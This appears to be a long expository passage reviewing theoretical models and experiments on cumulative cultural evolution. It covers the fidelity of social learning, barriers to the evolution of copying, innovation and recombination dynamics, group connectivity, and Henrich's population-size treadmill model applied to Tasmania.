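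As in Lewis and Laland's simulation, innovation mattered less than learning. Raising the chance of adding a level from 0.1 to 1 increased the average level by only about three, whatever the other parameter values. That increase may still be important, because the fishing and other marine foraging tools from Oceania with which Kempe and colleagues compare their results averaged between three and seven components, depending on the population.

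In this model, the average level rises at first and then stabilises, because newcomers find a more complex trait harder to learn. More accurate learning raises the level at which this happens. This is the main difference from Lewis and Laland's model, where greater accuracy can remove the limit altogether.

A sharper divide appears when Kempe and colleagues allow many traits, each with its own levels. Populations then have either a few simple traits or many complex ones, which they suggest correspond to nonhuman and human culture. They attribute the divide to the combined effect of learning accuracy and the number of cultural parents. Different combinations of the two can sustain the same complexity, so one cannot infer how accurately a population's members learn from the complexity of its tools.

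*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brains and social learning also evolve. Its threshold is in fidelity, at about 0.85 when social learning is already widespread. When most individuals start out learning alone, the threshold is close to 1, though the researchers say they may have exaggerated these results by making conditions hard for social learning. The simulation independently supports the idea that fidelity can have a threshold effect, but 0.85 measures the accuracy of learning and cannot be compared with a loss rate of 0.5.

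Lewis and Laland's simulation is good evidence that a handful of traits can become a growing stock without any new mental process, through a shift in the balance between gains and losses. The idea that better copying caused this shift in our ancestors comes from outside the simulation. Lewis and Laland cite comparative studies in which humans imitate faster, more accurately and more completely than other animals. But they knew of no data at the time on the fidelity of different ways of learning or on typical fidelity in different species, so they could not say how close any ape was to the threshold.

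## Why few species evolve accurate social learning

*Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) offers an explanation for why natural selection has not produced accurate copying in many species, even if slightly better copying can turn a handful of traditions into a growing stock. Accurate copying gives a large advantage only in a population that already has skills its members could not find alone. Building up such skills takes generations of accurate copying, so the first good copiers have little to copy.

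Boyd and Richerson distinguish two ways a young animal can come to behave like its elders. In local enhancement, it spends time where they are active and then learns the behaviour for itself. For example, a young monkey that follows its mother to certain trees may learn to eat the same fruit without ever watching her eat. In observational learning, the young animal learns a new behaviour by watching its elders do it.

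Only accurate social learning allows improvements to build up. Suppose an early hominin works out how to strike useful flakes from a stone. Companions who spend time around the same stones may discover flaking too, so local enhancement can keep the habit going. But if one talented individual finds a way to make better flakes, the improvement doesn't spread, because the others each have to discover flaking for themselves.

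Intelligence and social life do not seem to be enough to produce observational learning. Capuchin monkeys use tools, live in groups and master demanding tasks in captivity, yet Boyd and Richerson cite good laboratory evidence that capuchins do not learn by observation. Many songbirds imitate songs but little or nothing else. Boyd and Richerson therefore treat observational learning as a special capacity with drawbacks, and ask when its benefits would outweigh them.

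### The first copiers

In the first model, a skill raises an animal's fitness (roughly, its expected number of surviving offspring) by D. With probability γ per generation, the environment changes and the old skill becomes useless. An individual learner finds the current skill with probability δ, losing C_I in fitness. A social learner looks at n members of the previous generation. If any of them has a skill that still works, the social learner acquires it, losing C_S in fitness. Otherwise, it tries to learn the skill individually. The capacity for social learning lowers fitness by K whether or not the animal uses it.

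When social learners are rare, the animals they observe are all individual learners. Social learning then spreads only if

[1 − (1 − δ)^n](1 − γ)[D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the n animals has found the skill, and the second is the chance that the skill is still useful. The last factor is the gain from copying, which makes an animal more likely to acquire the skill and may also make the skill easier to acquire.

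When everyone is a social learner, the skill becomes more common over the generations, because animals that see nobody with the skill sometimes find it themselves and others then copy them. Boyd and Richerson solved this case for n = 1, where the left-hand side is the value for rare social learners divided by γ + (1 − γ)δ. This divisor is small if the skill is hard to find and the environment changes slowly.

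Suppose one animal in twenty finds the skill alone, the environment changes once in a hundred generations, and copying reduces fitness as much as learning alone does. With n = 1, the first social learners benefit only if the capacity for social learning reduces fitness by less than 4.7% of the value of the skill. Once everyone has the capacity, selection maintains it if the reduction is no more than 79% of that value. At 20%, for example, selection would maintain social learning in a population where everyone had it but would not spread it when it was rare.

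An easier skill narrows the gap, but animals gain less by copying a skill that most of them would discover anyway. Under the same assumptions about costs, the first copiers gain most when half the population can discover the skill alone. Very difficult skills therefore do little to get copying started, even though passing them on is most useful.

Whether social learners can fall back on individual learning also matters. In an earlier model by Alan Rogers, which *The evolution of social learning* reconstructs, copying that takes little effort spreads until copiers and individual learners coexist, but average fitness is then no higher than if everyone learned alone. So the spread of social learning is not in itself evidence that a population has started to accumulate anything.

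Boyd and Richerson's second model allows a behaviour to improve by degrees. Each animal starts from a blend of an inherited default and the behaviour of one randomly chosen elder. It then moves a fraction a of the way towards the best current behaviour through its own learning. The weight it gives to the elder can evolve, and giving the elder full weight costs C. Imitation can spread from rarity only if

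(1 − γ)aH > C

H measures how far, in fitness terms, an environmental change typically leaves the population from the best behaviour, and aH measures the gain from one lifetime of individual learning. If a is 0.05, an elder that never imitated anyone has covered 5% of that distance, so a learner that copies such an elder gains at most that 5%. A population of full imitators would cover 92% of the distance in fifty generations without an environmental change.

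This condition applies even to animals that imitate only a little, so evolving imitation in small steps does not avoid the problem. A little imitation is less of a burden than a lot, but it also brings less benefit. The barrier would disappear if the first step added almost no burden, perhaps because the brain already had most of what it needed for another reason. Boyd and Richerson think something like this is likely. Theory of mind, the ability to understand what others want and believe, may have evolved because it helped animals predict one another's behaviour, and only later made it possible to learn by watching.

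The barrier is also lower if learners can observe more elders. In the example above, observing ten elders instead of one raises the amount of fitness that the first social learners can give up for the capacity from 4.7% to 38% of the skill's value. With fifty elders, it is 87%, close to copying's maximum possible value of 94%. More contact with adults thus makes it easier both for the capacity to evolve and for a skill to persist once animals can copy it.

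Denton, Ram and Feldman (2023) extended this model in *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution* and found that Boyd and Richerson's conclusion holds in an infinite population only if n is small enough. It holds for larger n too if the population is finite, or if learners combine copying successful individuals with copying at random or following the majority. Such mixed strategies probably have this effect because learners who use them can easily overlook the one skilled individual among many.

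Denton and her co-authors found further obstacles even after everyone has become a social learner. Average skill rises less if the population starts without cumulative culture, if it is finite, or if how common a behaviour is influences learners. Denton (2024) presented the work at a conference in Durham and again concluded that several barriers may explain why cumulative culture is rare.

### Fidelity in a population with evolving brains

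In Boyd and Richerson's first model, a social learner that sees a useful skill always acquires it. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Michael Muthukrishna and three colleagues varied the accuracy of learning and let brains and learning habits evolve in response. They write this accuracy, or fidelity, as τ, the average share of a demonstrator's knowledge that a learner acquires. If the demonstrator has 100 units of knowledge and τ is 0.85, the learner acquires 85 on average, but may by chance get more or fewer. τ differs from p, which is the chance that an attempt to learn a whole skill succeeds.

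Each run starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and lasts 200,000 generations, which at human generation lengths is five or six million years. Four inherited traits evolve:

- brain size;
- the tendency to learn socially instead of alone;
- the tendency to learn from adults other than the parent;
- the ability to pick out knowledgeable adults.

A larger brain can hold more knowledge but increases the risk of death, and knowledge reduces that risk. Muthukrishna and his colleagues call a culture cumulative if an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge without learning from others.

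The simulation's rules suggest why the threshold for cumulative culture is close to 1 when everyone starts by learning alone, compared with about 0.85 when social learning is already widespread. A child who copies a parent that learned alone gets, on average, a fraction τ of what the parent found, while a child with the same brain size who learns alone can expect to find about as much as the parent did. Copying is therefore usually worse if τ is below 1, although parents who survived to reproduce tend to know more than average, which can offset some of the loss. This is copying's only advantage, because copying saves no effort in the simulation.

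Solitary learners also get a second chance to learn later in childhood, which social learners miss unless they have evolved to learn from adults other than their parent. This handicap may have raised the threshold.

Populations that start with universal social learning face the same problem at first, because nobody knows anything worth copying. Solitary learners quickly take over, but some social learning survives and spreads again once the solitary learners have built up enough knowledge to copy. The researchers think real ancestral populations fell between the two starting points, probably closer to solitary learning.

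Cumulative culture required more than high-fidelity transmission. Knowledge had to improve survival enough to outweigh the drawbacks of large brains. Individual learning had to be good enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless. Cumulative culture was most likely when knowledgeable individuals had only slightly more offspring than others. A larger reproductive advantage favoured large-brained solitary learners and left too little variation in social learning for selection to work on.

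τ is fixed in each run, and a higher value carries no penalty. The simulation therefore shows what happens to a lineage with a given level of accuracy, but not how accuracy would evolve. The researchers suspect that selection would increase accuracy under these conditions.

### When accurate copying is worth its cost

*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (Montrey and Shultz, 2020) presents a model that includes a penalty for accuracy. In the model, a trait has several features, such as the length, diameter and balance of a spear, and each has a best value. Learners start with an intuition about each value and can correct it by trying things out. A low-fidelity social learner infers the best length from the spears other people make, but its own mistaken intuition still affects the estimate, so some of what others have learned is lost each time. A high-fidelity learner copies another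 person's estimate exactly, perhaps because that person explains it.

The values Montrey and Shultz use to illustrate the model allow a comparison of high- and low-fidelity learning. An intuitive guess at the best value of each feature is off by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An individual learner makes about 23 trials at a cost of 0.005 each, which reduces the error to about 0.17 at a total cost of 0.113. A high-fidelity learner among such individuals reaches the same error, so it does better than they do if copying a feature costs less than 0.113. A low-fidelity learner loses some accuracy and needs many observations, so it does better only if each observation costs less than about 0.001, a fifth of the cost of a trial.

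High-fidelity learning can evolve despite a larger total reduction in fitness, but part of that reduction may be fixed, such as the part due to growing and maintaining extra brain tissue. If copying raises fitness by 0.1 per feature and the fixed reduction is 0.5, copying has a net benefit only for traits with more than five features. Accurate learning is therefore favored only above a threshold of trait complexity, which low-fidelity learning does not have.

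High-fidelity learning can be most costly and still evolve in populations where individuals learn a lot for themselves, because a copier then avoids the large cost of those trials. The trial cost that most favours high-fidelity learning is 56% lower than the one that most favours low-fidelity learning, but if trials have no cost, copying saves nothing. Accurate learning also needs difficult problems, since there is little to copy when the best solution is obvious. In the foraging simulation in *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers*, cumulative change likewise occurred only when tasks were very difficult and foragers could learn by observation, although simpler social learning was enough for traditions.

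Montrey and Shultz conclude that our ancestors probably met all of these conditions fairly well rather than any one of them perfectly. Tolerant groups and long childhoods would have helped by making it easier to learn both from others and alone.

In this model, high-fidelity learners do just as well when they are rare as when they are common. The comparison leaves out the improvements that would accumulate once accurate learning had spread, so the result only appears to contradict Boyd and Richerson. A copier benefits only by avoiding the loss of fitness that comes with individual learning. Both models therefore imply that accurate copying must first be beneficial as a better or easier way to acquire what individuals can already find. Montrey and Shultz also compare exact copying with a much less accurate kind, so their model does not show whether selection would favour a small gain in accuracy.

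### Teaching

Teaching can make learning more accurate, but it may require changes in both teacher and pupil. Boyd and Richerson describe earlier models by Marcus Feldman and his colleagues in which one gene affects the individual that passes on a behaviour and another affects the individual that receives it. In these models, transmission evolves only if both genes change.

Nakata and Takezawa (2023) summarise later models in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. In these models, adults can help children acquire skills by teaching them, but teaching puts the adults at a disadvantage, and more advanced skills are harder to learn. Under some conditions, teaching and cumulative knowledge evolve together.

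Nakata and Takezawa's own simulation measures how much teaching helps a population but does not let teaching evolve. Agents search a network for rewards, and the most distant rewards are the largest. A teacher repeatedly leads each pupil along a known path for part of the pupil's life, and the pupil explores alone for the rest. After one lesson on a five-step path, fewer than 6% of 10,000 pupils reached the reward on their next attempt.

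When agents had too little time to find distant rewards alone, populations did better with more teaching, even though this left less time for exploration. When the task was easier, exploration was more useful. Nakata and Takezawa conclude that teaching becomes more valuable as culture becomes more complex. If so, teaching would also have difficulty evolving while culture is still simple. Montrey and Shultz suggest a simpler beginning, in which adults give the young safe and easy opportunities to practise. Learning could then take less effort and risk, which would favour more elaborate teaching later.

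### Where the threshold lies and how a lineage reaches it

A model can locate a threshold without explaining how any population would cross it. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026), in *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, make this distinction explicit. In their model, different groups need different behaviours, and learners can use a visible sign of group membership, such as age, to decide whom to copy. Let L be the disadvantage of copying at random compared with learning alone, and B the benefit of choosing whom to copy in the best way. If L is greater than B, social learning spreads only once its share of all learning exceeds

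(L − B)/(L + B)

If L is 0.03 and B is 0.01, half of all learning must already be social. If B is 0.02, the threshold falls to a fifth, and at 0.03 it disappears. The threshold exists because information passes through more copiers when copying is common, and each well-chosen copy tends to remove some errors. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino say that their model "characterizes the threshold but not the crossing". Crossing it would require something outside the model, such as migration, a chance disturbance or a gradual fall in the burden of copying.

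Enquist and colleagues' model and Lewis and Laland's simulation also identify thresholds, but they do not show whether selection would move a population towards them. An animal that copies slightly better than its companions does not benefit from technologies its descendants might accumulate. Selection favours better copying only if it helps the animal or its close relatives now, even if the population is close to the threshold.

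The rarity of accurate social learning weakens the argument by some writers on AI that humans crossed the threshold with little evolutionary change. The last gain in accuracy may have been small, but it could have depended on theory of mind, tolerant groups, long childhoods and skilled individual learners, all of which may have taken millions of years to evolve. If a small gain had been enough for most clever, social animals, and had brought immediate benefits, more of them would probably have crossed the threshold.

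In Boyd and Richerson's models, the barrier depends on when the benefits arrive, so even a small cognitive change could face one. The existence of a barrier therefore does not show that the change was large. The models also do not establish how high the barrier was for our ancestors, because K and the other costs are assumed rather than measured.

The crossing may also have taken several attempts. In Joseph Noel Walker's *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, Boyd says it is a mistake to treat cumulative culture as either present or absent. He suggests that the psychology behind it evolved in steps, and that early technologies may have lasted for a while and then been lost. Even short-lived technologies would have given better copiers something to learn, and so could have lowered the barrier for a time.

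## Growth through innovation and recombination

Boyd and Richerson's first copiers would gain more if their companions were more inventive. In the earlier example with one elder to copy, if the share of animals that discover the skill alone rises from 5% to 20%, the most fitness the first copiers can give up for the capacity to copy rises from 4.7% to about 16% of the skill's value. *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2008) suggests that human culture may have started when a rise in individual creativity made copying worthwhile.

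They also think creativity was essential to what came later. Historical counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries can increase exponentially, or by a constant percentage in each period. They argue that cultural transmission alone cannot produce such growth, which also requires existing culture to make people more creative.

### When traits help to create traits

Suppose a population has x traits. In each time step it invents γ traits from scratch, creates δ more for every trait it already has, and loses a fraction λ of its traits. Then

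dx/dt = γ + δx − λx

(Boyd and Richerson used γ and δ for other quantities.) This is a simple form of the argument, not the 2008 model. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) describes that model as one in which invention increases with repertoire size while the rate of loss stays constant, as it does here.

If δ is zero, no trait helps to create another. Even a population that never lost anything would then gain only γ traits per step, so its repertoire would grow along a straight line. With losses, growth stops when the population loses as many traits as it gains. As long as δ is smaller than λ, this happens at

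x = γ/(λ − δ)

The table shows what happens to a population that starts with no traits, invents one from scratch per step (γ = 1) and loses 5% of its traits per step (λ = 0.05). The numbers are calculated from the equation.

| δ | Traits after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 5,000 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.049 | 95 | 632 | 993 | 1,000 |
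| 0.051 | 105 | 1,718 | 147,413 | no limit |

The last two populations are on opposite sides of the threshold, but after 100 steps they have 95 and 105 traits, and an observer could hardly guess that only one of them will stop growing. The other eventually grows by 0.1% per step, which doubles its repertoire about every 693 steps, or roughly 17,000 years if a step is a generation of 25 years. Crossing the threshold by a small margin therefore makes a large difference only after a very long time, unless something else speeds up growth.

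Fidelity and innovation are interchangeable here because the threshold depends only on whether δ exceeds λ. A population with a δ of 0.049 and a λ of 0.05 can cross it by raising δ to 0.051 or by reducing λ to 0.048, and either change gives the same eventual growth rate. Invention from scratch does not affect the threshold, since doubling γ only doubles the plateau.

But λ can't fall below zero, so better retention can never make the repertoire grow faster than δ allows, and can't produce runaway growth alone. This is compatible with Lewis and Laland's result, which ranked loss as more important than the creative processes, because their simulated populations always had some combination and modification.

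The claim that exponential growth requires culture to increase creativity assumes that the population is not itself growing exponentially. If the number of poets doubles every century and each poet writes as much as before, the output of poems also doubles every century. Culture might still cause this growth, since better tools can feed more people, but it would do so by increasing the number of poets rather than their creativity.

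### Combination and explosive growth

In the equation, each trait contributes the same amount to creation, however many other traits there are. Combination changes this because each new trait can be joined to every existing one. Ten traits make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the repertoire roughly quadruples the pairs. Suppose a fixed share of pairs yields a new trait each year and the population loses no traits. If the repertoire first doubles in 100 years, it doubles again in 50 and then in 25. The doubling times add up to 200 years, so the number of traits becomes infinite after 200 years. Under exponential growth, the doubling time is constant and the number of traits stays finite at any given time.

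Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, analyse a model in which groups of any size can combine. Each group of i items yields a new item at a rate α_i, and each existing item disappears at a rate μ. In the version they study most closely, α_i = Pα^i, so with α below 1 larger groups are less productive. A population with n items then gains new ones at a total rate of

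P[(1 + α)^n − 1]

The rate of invention thus rises exponentially with the number of items. In their example, P is 1, α is 0.01, nothing disappears and the population starts with 10 items. The number of items becomes infinite after about 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. By the same formula, the population takes about 195 of those units to go from 10 items to 100, and less than one to gain all the items after the 500th.

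They call this a "hockey-stick" pattern and propose that it explains how technology grew from perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool to billions of kinds of product today. The resemblance is weak evidence because an exponential curve also looks flat for a long time and then steep. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether doubling times became shorter, which rough counts of tools from a few periods do not reliably show.

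No real population can have infinitely many tools, so the model must fail at some point before the number of tools becomes infinite. The infinity also depends on treating time as continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that when time advances in steps, such models still grow explosively but do not reach infinity in finite time.

When items can disappear, Steel and colleagues prove that the repertoire always ends by either exploding or dying out. It never settles at a plateau. Their model has no invention from scratch, so a population that loses everything cannot start again. Adding such invention to a simple pairwise model gives

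dx/dt = γ + cx²/2 − λx

where c is the chance per step that a given pair yields a new trait, and x²/2 is approximately the number of pairs. Let γ be 1 and λ 0.05 as before, and let c be 0.001. A population that starts with nothing now settles at about 28 traits. But if it somehow acquired more than about 72, perhaps from its neighbours, its repertoire would grow without limit. Two populations with identical abilities could therefore end up with very different cultures because one started with more traits.

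A fall in the loss rate can have the same effect. If λ drops below about 0.0447, the plateau disappears and every population accumulates traits without limit. Just above that value, a population that starts with no traits would still stop at about 45. In the earlier equation, the plateau rises towards infinity as the population approaches the threshold, while here it jumps from a few dozen traits to no limit. This better matches the gap between chimpanzees and humans, although I chose the value of c to make the arithmetic clear and nobody has measured it.

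Below the threshold, this population's repertoire still grows slowly towards its plateau, and growth is also slow just above the threshold. With λ at 0.044, the repertoire gains only about one trait every 31 steps as it passes 44 traits, and it explodes about 740 steps after the start.

These equations track averages, so they leave out random variation. *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (2010) compares two ways for innovations to multiply. When innovations lead to others independently, the process can continue indefinitely only if each leads to more than one other on average, as with the infection. If they interact instead, the process always has some chance of avoiding extinction, however rarely two innovations combine.

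### What limits combination

Most combinations are useless, and finding the useful ones takes time. A thousand traits make almost 500,000 pairs. A population that can test 100 pairs a year would need about 5,000 years to try them all, and if one test in a hundred succeeds, it gains one trait a year. Adding traits would not raise that rate, because the number of tests limits it. Growth can therefore be explosive only if the population can test more combinations, or a larger share of its tests succeed, as the repertoire grows.

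People can raise their success rate by using what they know to choose what to combine, rather than choosing at random. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, studied the role of semantic knowledge, or knowledge of what things are like and what they are typically for. Someone who knows that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind has an idea of which objects are worth combining.

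In one simulation, individuals start with six basic items and combine up to three at a time. Those with semantic knowledge learn which items play similar roles in successful recipes. For example, if red paint works on a log, they become more likely to try blue paint. Offspring inherit this knowledge from a parent, but not the items or the recipes. Populations with only semantic knowledge, or only the ability to copy recipes from the most successful individual, soon stopped progressing. Populations with both found about twice as many items as those with copying alone, because copied recipes gave individuals more examples from which to generalise.

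Yaman and colleagues then gave a similar task to 1,243 people, who worked alone or in groups. Some saw pictures of familiar objects such as stones and branches, while others saw abstract symbols. Participants who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from one another, because nobody had found much to copy.

Semantic knowledge is probably at its most useful in this experiment, because the recipes were meant to make sense to someone who knows about real stones and branches. With an unfamiliar technology, knowledge of familiar objects could mislead people. Still, people learn much of this knowledge from others, so the results suggest a specific way that existing culture could increase creativity, as the 2008 argument requires.

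Learning may set another limit, as it does in Kempe and colleagues' simulation. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, argues that knowledge may become harder for each generation to acquire as it accumulates. In the growth equation, λ would then rise, or γ and δ would fall, as x increased.

### Bursts and collapses

Kolodny and colleagues simulated a population in which somebody occasionally makes a "lucky leap", an invention that does not depend on what the population already knows, such as the first fishing net. Each leap makes 1 to 20 related tools possible, such as a weight to sink the net or a similar net for catching animals on land. People can also combine the new tool with existing ones, although only some combinations are useful.

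In one set-up, each of 100 people has a 0.2% chance of a leap per time step, so a leap happens about every five steps. Each leap makes an average of 10.5 related tools possible, and people usually invent these soon afterwards. The repertoire therefore grows in bursts of about a dozen tools, with little change in between. Over many leaps, the average growth is linear.

Combination makes later bursts larger because the tool from each new leap can combine with more existing tools. Average growth is polynomial if tools from leaps can combine only with one another, and exponential if they can also join existing combinations. In an extended version, a combination can also be a breakthrough that makes new tools possible, and growth is sometimes faster than exponential.

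However, once tools can disappear by chance, the repertoire levels off under a wide range of conditions, even when all of these processes except the extended one operate. This is probably because the other processes depend on leaps, which occur at a constant rate regardless of the number of tools. The number of leap tools stops growing once they are lost as fast as they are gained, just as the repertoire does in the growth equation when δ is zero. Combination removes this limit only if its products can also replace or add to the leap tools as foundations for other tools.

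The same dependence causes collapses. If a population loses the net, it also loses the net weights and everything else that belongs with it. People who still have nets soon reinvent a lost weight, but recovering a lost net takes another lucky leap. When combinations are common, losing a recent leap tool does the most damage, because it has the most combinations attached to it. This last result assumes that a combination disappears only with its newest component, and it does not hold when combinations depend on all their components.

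Environmental change can also cause a collapse. When Kolodny and colleagues made the environment change about once every 10,000 steps, populations accumulated specialised tools and lost many of them at each change. When it changed about once every 100 steps, populations accumulated more tools that worked in both environments and lost a smaller share each time.

The number of tools a population maintains also depends on how knowledge is distributed. If 10% of a population of 100 know every tool and the rest know only half of them, the population maintains about as many tools as a population of fewer than 75 in which everyone knows every tool. Specialists' tools are easier to lose because fewer people know them.

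Kolodny and colleagues point out that a population whose tools stay the same for a long period may be between leaps, or it may have reached its limit and need a change in its environment, size or abilities before its toolkit can grow again. A burst of new tools in the archaeological record is therefore not in itself evidence that people had become more intelligent or better at copying.

### Too much contact

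A population needs different traits to combine, but copying tends to make people alike. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether groups could do better with less contact between their members. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six on a computer task.

Each participant had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus from three ingredients. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures, and two of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Good mixtures with A1 led to A2 and then A3, while those with B1 led to B2 and B3. Participants had to combine A3 with B3 to go further.

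In the fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after each attempt. The partly connected groups consisted of three pairs, and participants saw only their partner's remedies. From the 36th attempt, individuals occasionally moved between pairs. *Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks, reports two exchanges.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
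|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

These percentages correspond to seven of the 12 partly connected groups and none of the 12 fully connected groups finding both ingredients. If contact made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 200 such experiments. All seven groups then combined the two ingredients.

The fully connected groups did better at first. Participants adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery almost 70% of the time, so discoveries spread quickly through the group. But this also committed the group to one path. Once they had A2, going back to simple mixtures with B1 meant accepting a lower score, and on average these groups stopped improving on their best remedy after only 35 attempts.

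Five of the partly connected groups failed despite their separation. In three, all the pairs happened to follow the same path. In the other two, pairs on different paths met, but those with the worse remedy switched to the better one before the group had found both ingredients.

Derex and Boyd's task strongly favoured variety, because progress beyond the third level required both paths. An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts found that better-connected groups did better on a difficult search problem. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference in results to the task, since participants in the earlier study could move to any solution at any time without building up to it. In Derex and Boyd's task, ingredients were also easy to learn about, so isolated pairs did not risk losing what they knew. They expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best outside the laboratory.

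Later models support this. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that culture accumulated most in moderately fragmented populations. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* presents a model in which average payoffs are also highest at intermediate levels of contact. As contact increases, people invent steadily fewer different traits, but the highest level that any trait reaches rises.

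More contact can reduce λ, because a skill has more chances to pass to someone new, but it can also reduce δ, because people have fewer different traits to combine. This complicates the earlier argument about cultural parents, since extra parents may also spread one way of doing things at the expense of others.

Some human societies may be structured in a way that lets groups preserve different knowledge and also exchange it. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes research on the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in camps with intermittent contact. Together they use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual in the study knew all of them. This fits the idea, though it does not show that living this way made their knowledge grow faster.

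### When goals change along with technology

Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, argue that most models of this kind make unlimited growth too easy. If new traits are the only source of improvement and losses are at best neutral, a culture grows indefinitely whenever it gains traits faster than it loses them. The models leave out what traits are used for, even though a society might do better by simplifying its technology, and a new tool has little value if nobody has a use for it.

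Their simulation represents a society's culture as one string of 0s and 1s and its needs, problems and goals as another. The closer the match between the strings, the more effective the culture. Effectiveness E is 1 for identical strings and falls with the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If the culture has length C and the goals have length S, the society produces resources equal to

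SE − C(1 − E)

The first term is the benefit of meeting goals, and the second is the penalty for maintaining culture that does not fit them. Two strings of length ten with an effectiveness of 0.8 produce 8 − 2 = 6 units. A culture of length 20 with goals of length ten has an effectiveness of at most 0.5, which means a loss of at least 5 units.

Each society starts with two short strings and a reserve of 100 units, and the run ends if the society uses up the reserve. Changing either string uses resources. A change may lengthen the string, shorten it or alter one digit. The society always adopts a change that improves the match, and adopts other changes with a probability that Winters and Charbonneau varied separately for culture and goals.

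About 98% of runs ended this way. When societies adopted most changes regardless of their effect, culture and goals diverged and resources ran out. More societies survived when they adopted almost only improvements, but many stayed at strings of about 11 digits.

If culture and goals match perfectly at length ten, the society produces 10 units. Adding a goal that the culture cannot yet meet reduces this to about 9, and production rises to 11 only after the culture changes to meet it. A society that accepts only immediate improvements therefore never adds the goal. Sustained growth required enough random change to disturb a good match and enough selection to restore it. Longer strings then produced more resources, which allowed more changes, so growth accelerated.

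The 98% figure depends on which settings the researchers included, how much each society had in reserve and the assumption that every added goal increases potential resources by the same amount, so it does not estimate how often real societies fail. The finding that unlimited growth requires expanding goals also follows partly from the formula, which caps a society's output at S units. Whether real societies face a similar limit depends on how often better technology is useless without new goals.

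Mesoudi and Thornton's example of the car, which created a demand for better tyres, suggests that technology often creates new goals. If so, δ depends both on how cleverly people combine what they have and on how many new problems each solution creates. A species with a fixed set of needs might then stop accumulating technology even if it copied accurately and invented well.

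## Population size and copying error

A culture could also start to grow because more people share it, even if none of them copies or invents any better than before. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a population in which copying errors degrade a skill every generation and a few exceptional learners improve it. A larger population has more exceptional learners. Anthropologists call this the treadmill model, because a population has to keep making improvements just to maintain its skills.

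### How the treadmill works

Suppose that everyone in a population of N people makes arrows, and a number z measures how good each person is at it. Every learner in the next generation copies the best arrow-maker, but most do worse. The most common result is α below the best arrow-maker's skill, so α is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Learners also make different mistakes and guesses, which spread their results around this value. The amount of spread is β, and because of it a few learners surpass the expert. (Steel and colleagues used α for something else.)

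Henrich drew the results from a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail. The average result is 0.577β above the most common one, and the best of N results is about β ln N above the average. By copying the best person instead of an average one, learners gain β ln N, but they then fall short of that person by an average of α − 0.577β. Average skill therefore changes each generation by

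−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

and it rises only if N is greater than

e^(α/β − 0.577)

The table shows what these formulas give when β is 1.

| α/β | People needed to maintain the skill | Change in skill per generation among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | +3.5 |
| 7 | 620 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,670 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.5 |

Simulations in *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, gave similar figures, about 639 people for a ratio of 7 and 4,806 for a ratio of 9. N includes only people who could learn the skill from one another. Mesoudi points out in *Model 9*, a tutorial on the same equations, that this may be fewer than the number living in the area.

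More accurate copying can compensate for a much smaller population. Reducing α by an eighth, from 8 to 7, lowers the number of people needed by 63%. In a population of 1,000, the same reduction turns a steady loss of skill into a steady gain. But more accurate copying helps only if it lowers α relative to β. If all deviations from the expert became half as large, α and β would both halve and the population would need as many people as before, because lucky deviations are the model's only source of improvement.

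### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had simpler tools than Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland when European explorers arrived. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the mainland at the end of the last ice age. Henrich argues that over roughly the next 8,000 years its people lost valuable skills, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs. About 4,000 people lived there in the eighteenth century, according to a *Discover* article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012).

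On this account, isolation reduced the number of people Tasmanians could learn from. If that number fell from, say, 40,000 to 4,000, the α/β of the hardest skill they could maintain would fall from 11.2 to 8.9. Skills between those values would deteriorate until people gave them up, even though nobody had become less intelligent. Easier skills would survive.

Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, review the objections. Bone points are the only tool whose loss archaeologists have documented, and they were simpler than some of the stone tools Tasmanians kept making. There is no evidence that the points got worse before they disappeared. Nearly all of them date from extremely cold periods, when people probably used them to make clothing, so a warmer climate could explain why people stopped making the points. Tasmanians still wore simple skin cloaks in the colder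 months.

They may also have had good reason to give up fishing, which some researchers regard as another harmful loss. Their diet had plenty of protein but too little carbohydrate. The fish they had been catching were lean, while shellfish supplied some of the carbohydrate they lacked.

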